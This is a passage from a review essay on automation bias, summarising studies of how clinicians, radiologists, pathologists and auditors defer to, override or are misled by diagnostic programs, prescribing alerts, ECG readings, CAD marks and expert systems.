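The complaint about control resembles Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn's worry that a computer system can reduce people to a mechanical role. The warnings were that doctors would obey diagnostic programs, but the developers of INTERNIST-1 were trying to solve the opposite problem, that most doctors weren't using them. This is some evidence against the idea that professionals readily hand over their judgment to any impressive machine, though it isn't evidence about the doctors who did consult one.

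QMR's design should also have made deference harder. A doctor can't just accept a list of 135 diseases, and one who asks for criticism of her diagnosis has to form it first. But a ranked list can still lead her to drop a correct idea because it appears far down, or take up a wrong one because it is at the top.

### Gains and losses from consulting a program

Charles Friedman led the largest early experiment on this question, reported in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999). The 216 participants came from three American medical centres and were equal numbers of experienced internists, senior trainees and final-year medical students. Half used QMR, and half used ILIAD, which ranked diseases by estimated probability. None of the centres had helped to develop either program.

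The researchers prepared 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Each participant worked through nine of them, first listing possible diagnoses without help and then listing them again after using the program. One participant's data were lost, which left 1,935 consultations. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was on the list.

| Before the consultation | On the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards | Total |
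|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on the list | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 consultations and dropped it in 117. Those 117 were 6% of all consultations, but 15% of those in which the participant had started with the correct diagnosis.

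Friedman and colleagues counted changes in the participants' lists, not agreement with the program, so the 6% is not the rate at which doctors followed bad advice. A participant might have dropped the correct diagnosis because the program ranked something else higher, or because she had second thoughts while typing in the findings. Some of the 117 losses and 232 gains would probably have happened without a program, but no group reconsidered the cases without one, so the number is unknown.

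The students improved more than the trainees and the experienced doctors, perhaps because they deferred more or perhaps because they had more to learn from the program. A score for the quality of the whole list rose by an average of 0.45 standard deviations with QMR and 0.20 with ILIAD, even though ILIAD covered 920 diseases and QMR only 623.

Another experiment suggests that doctors' results depended heavily on the quality of the program's information. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999), 108 doctors used QMR to diagnose written cases. They did better on easier cases and on those for which QMR could provide better information. Doctors could not have avoided bad advice just by choosing the best program. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* compared QMR, ILIAD and two rivals on 105 difficult cases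 written by ten experts, and found that no program came first on every measure.

Friedman's trial gives limited support to the claim that individuals follow wrong advice. Participants lost at most 15% of their correct diagnoses, and they had to consult the program on every case. In practice, doctors would mostly consult it when they were unsure, so they would have fewer correct diagnoses to lose, but they might also be less able to recognise a bad suggestion. The trial cannot show which of these effects would matter more.

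### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Programs that alert doctors without being asked are almost as old as programs that wait for questions. In 1976 Clement McDonald reported a trial in which nine doctors received computer suggestions about problems such as high blood pressure or possible liver damage from a drug. According to Miller's slides, the doctors acted on 22% of these problems without a suggestion and 51% with one, so even with suggestions they did not act on about half.

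Prescribing software now gives similar warnings on a much larger scale. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and displays an alert if the order breaks a rule. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems.

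Clinicians may override an alert after considering it or by reflex. The same review describes a large teaching hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Staff later classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, which leaves about four important alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

Some alerts are faulty, and clinicians are right to dismiss them when they appear in error. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

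A doctor who overrides an alert may still agree with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, the reason they chose was that they would first measure the blood pressure again, look at the patient's record or talk to the patient. Those are sensible steps before changing a prescription, but a doctor could also choose one of these reasons just to close the alert.

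To find out how many overrides are justified, researchers have to review patients' records. David Bates and colleagues did this in a 1999 trial of reminders about laboratory tests that seemed to repeat earlier ones. Doctors cancelled 300 of 437 tests after a reminder and went ahead with the other 137. On review, 41% of those 137 overrides appeared justified. Most of the overrides therefore appeared unjustified, which fits the finding by Dawes, Faust and Meehl that experts make too many exceptions to formulas. However, doctors may take more care over drugs, because a dangerous prescription is much more serious than a needless blood test.

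Override rates also vary widely by alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology, where many patients take these drugs for years.

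The patient's history seems to have made the biggest difference. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not, as calculated from the study's figures. A doctor who knows that a patient has tolerated a drug has her own evidence to set against the alert. Without that evidence, she has little basis for disagreeing with a genetic warning, so she almost always accepts it. The 4% override rate could mean that the alerts gave good advice, that doctors deferred to them, or both.

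High override rates are good evidence that individual doctors do not automatically follow every instruction on a screen, but they provide no evidence about what doctors do when the software displays nothing.

### An experiment with missing and false alerts

Lyell and colleagues tested both situations in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees and asked each to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to order. One drug on every list was clearly unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine unsafe orders as potentially lethal and five as serious.

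For three of the patients, the students knew they had no alerts. For another three, the software correctly warned about the unsafe drug. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one. Students could respond to an alert by removing the drug or by overriding the alert and giving a reason. They had a standard drug reference throughout. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts against the reference.

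The researchers counted prescribing the unsafe drug as an omission error, and leaving out the safe one because of an alert as a commission error. For comparison, they also counted how often students left out a safe drug when there was no false alert.

| Alerts | Prescribed the unsafe drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

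Without alerts, the students caught about half of the unsafe drugs. When the software failed to flag these drugs, they caught only 22%, missing more than half of those they would have caught on their own. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the patients and drugs were comparable and the students had been warned. False alerts had an even larger effect on how the students judged the safe drugs.

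The students could still tell false alerts from correct ones to some extent, since they overrode about 36% of the false alerts but only 8% of the correct ones. Those who overrode a false alert often explained that the reference listed no such problem. Correct alerts cut the total number of prescribing errors by 59%, while incorrect alerts increased it by 87%.

How these effects balance depends on how often the software fails. If the students' error rates stayed the same, software that missed fewer than about 59% of the unsafe drugs would still reduce the number of unsafe drugs they prescribed. But false alerts for more than about 4% of patients would lead the students to leave out more safe drugs than they did with no software, and that 4% is calculated from a small benefit that may be due to chance. A hospital might accept this trade if most of the safe drugs had good substitutes, but not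 if patients went without a drug they badly needed.

Several features of the experiment probably exaggerated the bias. No real patients were involved, the students had little prescribing experience, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic systems. Experience would probably help, as it did for the mammogram readers described in *Augmentation or erosion*, though even the most experienced of them often followed wrong suggestions. The researchers had also told the students to deal with any error by leaving the drug out, which took less effort than giving a reason for an override.

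Wrong advice can also mislead practising doctors. In a 2014 experiment that Lyell's paper describes, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in a series of scenarios and then showed them advice. When the advice was wrong, the doctors switched from correct to incorrect answers (negative consultations) often enough for the effect to be statistically significant. The large benefit and the new errors that Lyell found also fit an earlier review of the research by Goddard's group.

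### Ignoring alerts and relying on them

The same software can give a doctor good reason to ignore its alerts and to relax when there are none. She may therefore trust it too much even if she dismisses nine alerts out of ten.

Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions, 10 of them dangerous. The software displays an alert for nine of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, for 99 (10%) of the 990 safe ones. If she dismisses all 108 alerts without reading them, she will be right 92% of the time. The other 892 prescriptions produce no alert, and only one of them is dangerous, so she will be right 99.9% of the time if she assumes they are all safe.

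Both habits are reasonable on average, but together they are worse than either alone. She overrides nine correct alerts and fails to look for the tenth danger. She would seem very independent in a study of overrides, but in an experiment like Lyell's she might miss most of the unsafe drugs that produced no alert. The students in that experiment saw at most one alert per patient, and half of the alerts were correct. This is probably one reason they accepted so many false alerts, while doctors in hospitals dismiss so many.

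A hospital can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive. Suppose it now displays alerts for only 1% of the safe prescriptions and for seven of the 10 dangerous ones. The doctor sees about 17 alerts instead of 108, and around 40% of them are correct, so they are worth reading. But three dangerous prescriptions now produce no alert, and she has more reason to trust the software. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias. Reducing false alarms should therefore make doctors less likely to override alerts carelessly, but it may also make them more likely to defer to the software when it is wrong.

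The effort of checking affects both habits. To check an alert, a doctor has to stop and look something up, but she can dismiss it with a click. To check for dangers the software has missed, she has to examine every prescription with nothing to prompt her. Doctors may avoid even a small effort. In a 1980 trial that Miller cites, McDonald's group added references to the medical literature to their reminders and kept copies of the articles close at hand. The references did not significantly increase the doctors' response to the reminders, and the doctors read none of the articles, whether they acted on a reminder or ignored it.

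Lyell and colleagues report that people who look at less of the available information tend to make more commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice, but that some people make these errors even after seeing all the information they need.

A heavy workload makes it harder to check a computer's advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The same pressures encourage doctors to close alerts unread. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which doctors paid less attention to each alert as the number of alerts per visit increased. But in Lyell's experiment, neither longer cases nor an interruption changed the amount of automation bias. The researchers suspected that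 their long cases were not hard enough, since students without alerts missed about half of the unsafe drugs in both short and long cases.

Over time, doctors can start dismissing alerts automatically. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, warns that habitual overriding leads clinicians to overlook correct alerts. A doctor who overrides alerts out of habit isn't deferring to the software, but she isn't exercising judgment either. People who warned about expert systems mostly imagined a professional who stops thinking because the computer seems so good, but a doctor can also stop thinking about the computer's advice because it is usually useless.

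Hospitals can decide which alerts a doctor may dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that divided its alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and only 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of problem, which may explain some of the difference. But the figures suggest that the hospital's settings strongly influenced which prescriptions went ahead, whatever the doctors thought of the advice. The study recommends that pharmacists reserve the mandatory level for drugs that a patient should not have at all.

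Lyell and colleagues would prefer that doctors look for errors themselves and use the software as an independent second check. That would protect patients against both missing and false alerts, but it would also take up much of the time the software might have saved. The training and prompts that researchers have tried so far have done little to make people check.

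## Computer readings of heart tracings and medical images

A doctor who wants to check a drug alert usually has to look something up, but when a program reads a heart tracing or scan, she can check its answer against the image in front of her. The program's mistakes should be easier to catch, at least for a doctor who is good at reading that kind of image. Specialists can also establish the right answer afterwards, so researchers can count how many of the program's mistakes she missed.

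### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and many machines print a suggested diagnosis with it. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues compared how accurately doctors read ECGs when given a correct computer reading, an incorrect one or none. Correct readings helped the doctors, and incorrect ones misled them. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) similarly reports that when the computer proposed a single diagnosis, readers became more accurate if it was right and substantially less accurate if it was wrong. Readers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, so telling doctors to take extra care when unsure would probably not prevent many of these errors.

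Misdiagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke, show how such errors can affect patients. Doctors often treat the condition with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reinterpreted 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer had wrongly diagnosed 382 of the patients. For 92 of them (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

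Another 2004 finding was that the wrong reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes, in 43 of the same patients. Such a mistake may persist because a normal ECG the next day doesn't disprove the diagnosis. Doctors expect normal ECGs between episodes.

In Swedish primary care, the computer made fewer mistakes than in Bogun's study, but doctors corrected a smaller share of them. According to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the software diagnosed one of these two related conditions in 988 patients and was wrong in 89. Doctors left 36 of these errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need. This would be expected if people check a more reliable program less carefully, but the Swedish doctors may also have had less practice at reading ECGs. With only 89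 misdiagnosed patients, the true share of uncorrected errors could also be anywhere from about 30% to 51%. Patients were still better off with the more accurate software, since fewer than 4% of those it diagnosed were left with an uncorrected error, compared with more than 8% in Bogun's study.

Neither study recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the computer's reading, so negative consultations can't be counted in either. Some doctors may have accepted the reading without looking at the tracing, and others may have looked but been unable to tell whether the reading was right. Bogun and colleagues recommended teaching doctors more about what atrial fibrillation looks like on an ECG, which would help those who couldn't tell but do little for those who didn't look. Both studies also began with patients whom the computer had diagnosed with the condition, so they could find commission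 errors but not cases that both the computer and the doctor missed.

Many clinicians say they distrust these programs. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study, reports that most participants distrusted current computer readings, and one called them "wildly inaccurate". Some had learned to ignore them during training. One clinician recalled an ECG that the computer had labelled as a serious heart attack, though the clinician could see no sign of one. Such distrust may be why doctors corrected three-quarters of the wrong readings in Bogun's study, but it evidently does not protect every patient. A general distrust of a program may not help a busy doctor notice which of its readings is wrong.

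### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs help people read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The program marks areas that might contain a cancer, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Because the program only adds marks to images the reader would examine anyway, it may seem unable to make a careful reader miss anything.

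A British trial tested a computer-aided detection program called R2 ImageChecker with 50 readers and 180 sets of mammograms. It found no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But the program left only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers unmarked, too few to show how readers responded when it missed one.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, designed a test in which the program failed much more often. They gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. They chose the cases so that the program had missed 20 of the cancers, either by leaving the images unmarked or by marking the wrong places. To stop readers from noticing the change, the researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that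 in the earlier sets.

The readers caught only 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether the cases were difficult, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the program. Those readers caught significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the program had not marked correctly.

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they decided on the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The others were radiographers and breast clinicians, whom the original trial classed as less qualified. This imbalance should, if anything, have favoured the group with CAD, so the finding that this group did worse is more convincing.

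The errors were omission errors. The researchers had told readers to look at the films before the program's output, but many seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. That is partly reasonable in ordinary screening. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and that the program marks 90% of the cancers, as one earlier evaluation found, and 73% of the healthy cases, as in this experiment. A woman with no marks on her mammograms then has about a 0.2% chance of cancer, roughly a third of the average. That would justify slightly less suspicion, but not ignoring an abnormality the reader can see. The readers in the experiment also had no way to know that the program would miss two-thirds of the cancers.

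Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, describes a similar pattern in other research on CAD. With the program, doctors found only slightly more of the cancers it marked than they did without it (83.1% versus 82.7%), but fewer of the cancers it didn't mark (30.1% versus 37.4%).

### Why CAD helped some readers and hindered others

Averaging over all readers and cancers can hide such effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial to look for them. Each reader in the trial had seen every case once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart.

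Povyakalo and colleagues measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. Every reader caught 18 of the 60 cancers. They measured each reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled. A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women scores 0.6, and one who decides by tossing a coin scores about 0. The researchers then fitted equations that use a reader's ability and a cancer's difficulty to estimate her chance of catching it with and without CAD.

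Computer-aided detection made the 44 less discriminating readers 1.6 percentage points more likely to catch the 45 easier cancers, but it made the six most discriminating readers 14.5 points less likely to catch the 15 harder ones.

The likely explanation is that the CAD program tended to miss the same cancers that readers found difficult. It marked most of the easier cancers, so its marks could help a weaker reader catch one she had overlooked. It failed to mark most of the harder ones, but a weaker reader would often have missed those anyway, so she had little to lose. A strong reader who would have spotted one by herself could take the missing mark as a reason to doubt her own judgment. Strong readers therefore had more correct judgments to lose, even if they trusted the program no more than weaker readers did.

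The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Povyakalo and colleagues were exploring the data and chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. Six readers and 15 cancers make only 90 readings, so a drop of 14.5 points amounts to about 13 more misses. The six were also classed as top readers because they did well without CAD, and some of that was probably luck that would not recur when they used it. The researchers thought this had little influence, because readers' discriminating ability was not statistically significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught without CAD. But the correlation was close to significance, so luck may explain part of the drop.

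### Wrong suggestions from a simulated program

A CAD mark draws attention to an area without giving a diagnosis. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when a program appears to give a complete answer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI program, and in 12 of 40 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong.

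Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the program's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave considerable protection against wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when given one.

Both figures in each pair come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so they don't show how much worse readers did with wrong suggestions than with none. Right suggestions presumably helped to produce the 79.7%. If, for example, an inexperienced reader would have chosen the correct category 65% of the time without help, right suggestions would have added about 15 percentage points and wrong ones would have taken away about 45.

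On that assumption, the overall effect depends on how often the program is wrong. With errors in 30% of cases, as in the experiment, the reader would be right 62% of the time and would do better alone. With errors in 5% of cases, she would be right 77% of the time. The program would do more harm than good if it erred in more than about a quarter of cases. A hospital would probably notice the errors long before they became that common, and its radiologists might stop trusting the program. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but the size of the effect may be different with a program that is usually right.

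The results are also harder to apply to practice because the researchers only pretended to have a program. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) refers to a "purported AI program". A real program's mistakes usually follow some pattern, so radiologists who use it every day may learn which images it handles badly. In a simulation, the researchers choose where to plant the mistakes. If they plant them on clear images, readers may catch them more easily than a real program's mistakes, which are more likely to occur on ambiguous images. The simulation could therefore have exaggerated or understated the problem. The readers also knew that no woman's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful.

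The readers may not have made these mistakes because of any special trust in computers. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube's group in which people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. If that is typical, doctors may follow a program's wrong suggestion for much the same reasons as a colleague's. This counts against the part of the fear that machines would have special authority. It is not very reassuring, though, because a program can give advice on every image, while a colleague usually gives an opinion only when asked.

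### Pathologists with a working program

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real program's mistakes rather than invented ones. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number before some genetic tests that guide cancer treatment. One common method requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent.

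The experts first estimated the percentages alone. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with the program's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues had trained the program on one collection of breast cancer images, but the study images came from three collections, including one of bowel cancer. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

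The program improved the experts' estimates on average. Without the time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7; with the limit, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts switched to the program's side of the 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assisted assessments. In 29 of these, the switch corrected the expert's error. In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted assessments, the expert had been right and the program was wrong.

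Harmful changes could outnumber helpful ones while the average estimate improved because an expert can cross the 25% threshold in the wrong direction and still end up closer to the truth. Suppose that an image has 27% tumour cells and an expert first estimates 45%. If she lowers her estimate to 24% after seeing the program's, her error falls from 18 points to 3, but she is now on the wrong side of the threshold. Experts can also defer to the program a good deal without crossing the threshold.

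To measure that, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the program's. The expert's had a weight of 0.55 and the program's 0.44, so experts typically moved a little less than halfway towards the program's estimate. Giving the program that much influence can be reasonable, because when two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average is usually better than either. However, the program also influenced the experts when its advice was poor, although less strongly.

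Under the time limit, the two weights became almost equal. Each half of the assessments had 19 negative consultations, but the experts' average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points to 28 under the limit. These averages come from very few cases, so time pressure may matter less than they suggest.

More experienced experts relied on the program less, which matches the pattern in Dratsch's experiment. But experts who felt more confident while using the program relied on it more, so, as with the ECG readers, confidence was not a sign that they had resisted bad advice.

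As in the trial of QMR and ILIAD, no group assessed the cases twice without the program. Some of the 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones would probably have happened anyway, especially on images near the threshold.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 7% can't be compared directly with the much larger figures from Dratsch's experiment, because it covers all assisted assessments and Dratsch's figures cover only the cases in which the program was wrong. The table puts several studies on both scales, calculated from their figures. For the ECG studies, the last column covers all patients whom the computer diagnosed with one of the conditions studied.

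| Readers | Errors when the computer was wrong | The same errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who ordered ECGs (Bogun and colleagues) | 24% | 8% |
| Swedish primary care doctors | 40% | 4% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% | 24% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 55% | 16% |
| Pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | Not reported | 7% |

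The gap between the radiologists and the pathologists is much smaller in the last column, and a difference in study design explains some of the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an error only if the expert had been right before she saw the program's estimate. Dratsch's radiologists did not give a first judgment, so their errors include ratings they would have got wrong without the program. Even when the suggestion was right, they chose the wrong category about a fifth of the time. If we subtract that share as a rough allowance for their own mistakes, wrong suggestions caused extra errors in about 18% of all cases for the inexperienced readers and 11% for the very experienced ones.

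The 11% is not far from the pathologists' 7%, and more than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years' experience. The tasks also differed, in that a reader can simply adopt a suggested BI-RADS category, while a pathologist who sees a percentage can move their own estimate part of the way towards it.

The calculation can't be done in the other direction, because Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often the program was wrong when the expert had been right. If this happened in 120 of the 560 assessments, the experts abandoned their correct judgment in 32% of those cases. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports that participants accepted 50% of the wrong written recommendations.

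### AI in real screening

Half of the cases in Alberdi's test were cancers, compared with about five or six per 1,000 women in real breast screening. Readers may behave differently when cancers are that rare than when they know a researcher is testing them. Results from real screening avoid this problem, but they usually include less information about what each reader was thinking.

The older CAD programs did not do well in practice. Roy and colleagues cite a large study by Fenton's group that measured how reliably readers ranked women with cancer as more suspicious than women without it. Readers scored 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the laboratory evidence that CAD can hinder readers, but does not show whether they missed unmarked cancers, recalled too many healthy women because of false marks, or both.

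Modern AI programs have produced much better results. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises the findings, including results published in 2025 and 2026. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

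The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so AI-supported screening met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading. It detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

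All of these figures measure the joint result of the program and its readers. They don't measure deference, because the trial did not compare each reader's judgment before and after seeing the program's output. MASAI found 140 more detected cancers per 100,000 women with AI support than without it. The same difference would result if the program revealed 140 cancers that readers would have missed and caused them to miss none, or if it revealed 200 and falsely reassured them about another 60.

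The interval cancer rate puts some limit on how much harm that deference could have done overall. If readers had often dismissed visible cancers because the program gave a low score, many of those cancers should have appeared before the next screening and raised the rate with AI support, but the rate did not rise. A smaller number of women could still have been harmed, because gains elsewhere could have offset the missed cancers, and some of those cancers would not cause symptoms until later. The trial was also not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

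MASAI did use the program's risk score to determine whether one person or two would read each woman's mammograms, which is how it saved so much work. A radiologist still read every examination, but when the score was low she had no colleague to catch her mistakes. Here an institution turned a score into a rule, though it did so openly and tested the rule in a randomised trial. If a low score also makes the only reader less careful, her mistakes are less likely to be caught than under standard reading.

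Other programs work without a specialist reader. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a program looked for damage to the retina, and no specialist had to check its reading at the clinic. The program detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Since no specialist is there to defer to such a program, the important questions are how accurate it is and who is responsible for its mistakes.

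Where specialists remain, they could lose the skill they need to disagree with the program. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when AI pointed out possible growths during the examination and in 40.4% when it did not. But *Augmentation or erosion* also describes a study in which doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become part of their routine. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors could become more dependent on the program even if they never followed a wrong suggestion, because they would be less able to find what it missed.

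## Auditors, managers and officials

Banks, accounting firms and government agencies also began to use expert systems in the 1980s. Some firms now require their staff to use such programs, and some agencies let software make decisions that officials used to make.

### Credit decisions at American Express

In the late 1980s American Express introduced Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system for its authorizers, the employees who decided whether to approve unusual purchases. The company's charge cards had no preset spending limit, so somebody had to judge whether a customer who suddenly wanted to buy expensive jewellery could pay. Computers approved routine purchases and passed doubtful ones to an authorizer, who searched several databases while the customer waited in the shop. The expert system took over the search, applied rules taken from experienced authorizers, and recommended approving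 or refusing the purchase.

The American Express system was open-loop, meaning that the authorizer could reject its recommendation. The authorizer answered to American Express, which lost the money if the customer didn't pay.

Such an arrangement can encourage deference even in someone who doesn't trust the program. If an authorizer overrides a refusal and the customer fails to pay, the company has a record of her mistake, but if she accepts a wrong refusal, nobody learns that the customer would have paid. Suppose the program recommends refusing 100 purchases, and 80 of those customers would have paid. An authorizer who refuses all 100 makes 80 mistakes that her manager can't count, instead of the 20 countable ones she would make by approving them all. Making people answer for their decisions can therefore have the wrong effect if only some of their errors come to light, though this example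 doesn't show that American Express's staff behaved that way.

### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998 two accounting researchers, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, published a theory of how professionals use expert systems. According to Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018), it grew out of concern about the systems' unintended consequences. In the 1980s the major professional firms had promoted expert systems as a way to share expertise and reduce labour costs, but about a decade later they had all but abandoned them. Arnold and Sutton therefore asked why professionals so often did without the systems, as well as what would happen to those who relied on them.

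The theory has eight propositions, which Sutton, Arnold and Holt set out and revise in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (2022). The first four concern reliance, which means considering a system's methods and output when making one's own decision. Reliance defined this way is broader than deference, because an auditor who considers the program's answer and then rejects it has still relied on it.

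People with little experience of a task rely on a program most, and rely on it less as they learn. Experienced professionals rely on it more when the task is complex, when they are familiar with the program, and when it works through the problem much as an expert would, a condition known in the theory as cognitive fit. A senior tax adviser might ignore a program when she prepares a simple tax return but consult it about an international merger, if she has used it before and its steps make sense to her. She might also reject a program that reaches good answers in a way she doesn't recognise, which could help explain why firms gave up on their systems.

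The next two propositions are about people who do rely on the program. Arnold and Sutton thought it should act as an "electronic colleague", exchanging views with an expert as another expert would, and they predicted that experts who relied on it in this way would make better decisions. A novice is in a weaker position. She has to collect and interpret the facts the program needs, so her misunderstandings affect its answer, and she doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is reasonable. This is awkward for employers, because much of an expert system's commercial appeal is that it might let junior staff do an expert's work.

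A novice might do worse with a program than without it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* argued in 1989 that this can easily happen even when the program is significantly more accurate than the person. Suppose that a junior auditor would be right in 70 of 100 cases by herself and the program is right in 80. They are both right in 60, only the program is right in 20, and only she is right in 10. If she rejects the program's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the program is right, and accepts it in 8 of the 10 where only she is right, her total falls to 67. She would be right in about 75 if she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed. She could choose worse than a coin if the program's correct answers tend to surprise her and its mistakes tend to look plausible.

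In their last two propositions, Arnold and Sutton predicted that continued use of a program would erode auditors' skills and that widespread use would slow the growth of knowledge in the profession. An expert system contains what specialists knew when they built it. If later specialists don't practise the task or argue about how to do it, there may be little new knowledge to add.

### What happened when researchers tested the theory

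The conditions for reliance have held up fairly well. Sutton and Arnold are assessing their own theory, and Arnold worked on some of the tests, but they also report results that cause difficulties for it. A 2005 experiment by Hampton set out to test all four conditions together. It couldn't test familiarity, because all the participants said they were highly familiar with the program, but it supported the other three.

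Williams examined more than 100,000 credit risk assessments for a 2020 dissertation, which Sutton and colleagues count as strong support for the whole reliance model. The study measured complexity by how many pieces of information the scoring program used, so its findings may apply more to complicated programs than to difficult loan applications. It has the advantage of using real decisions, but records of such decisions don't usually show what the assessor would have decided without the program.

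Several experiments also support the prediction about novices. In an experiment on insolvency, the program made novices' judgments more biased, while experts used its advice to reduce biases they already had. In research on tax work, novices overreacted to certain prompts, but more experienced people did not.

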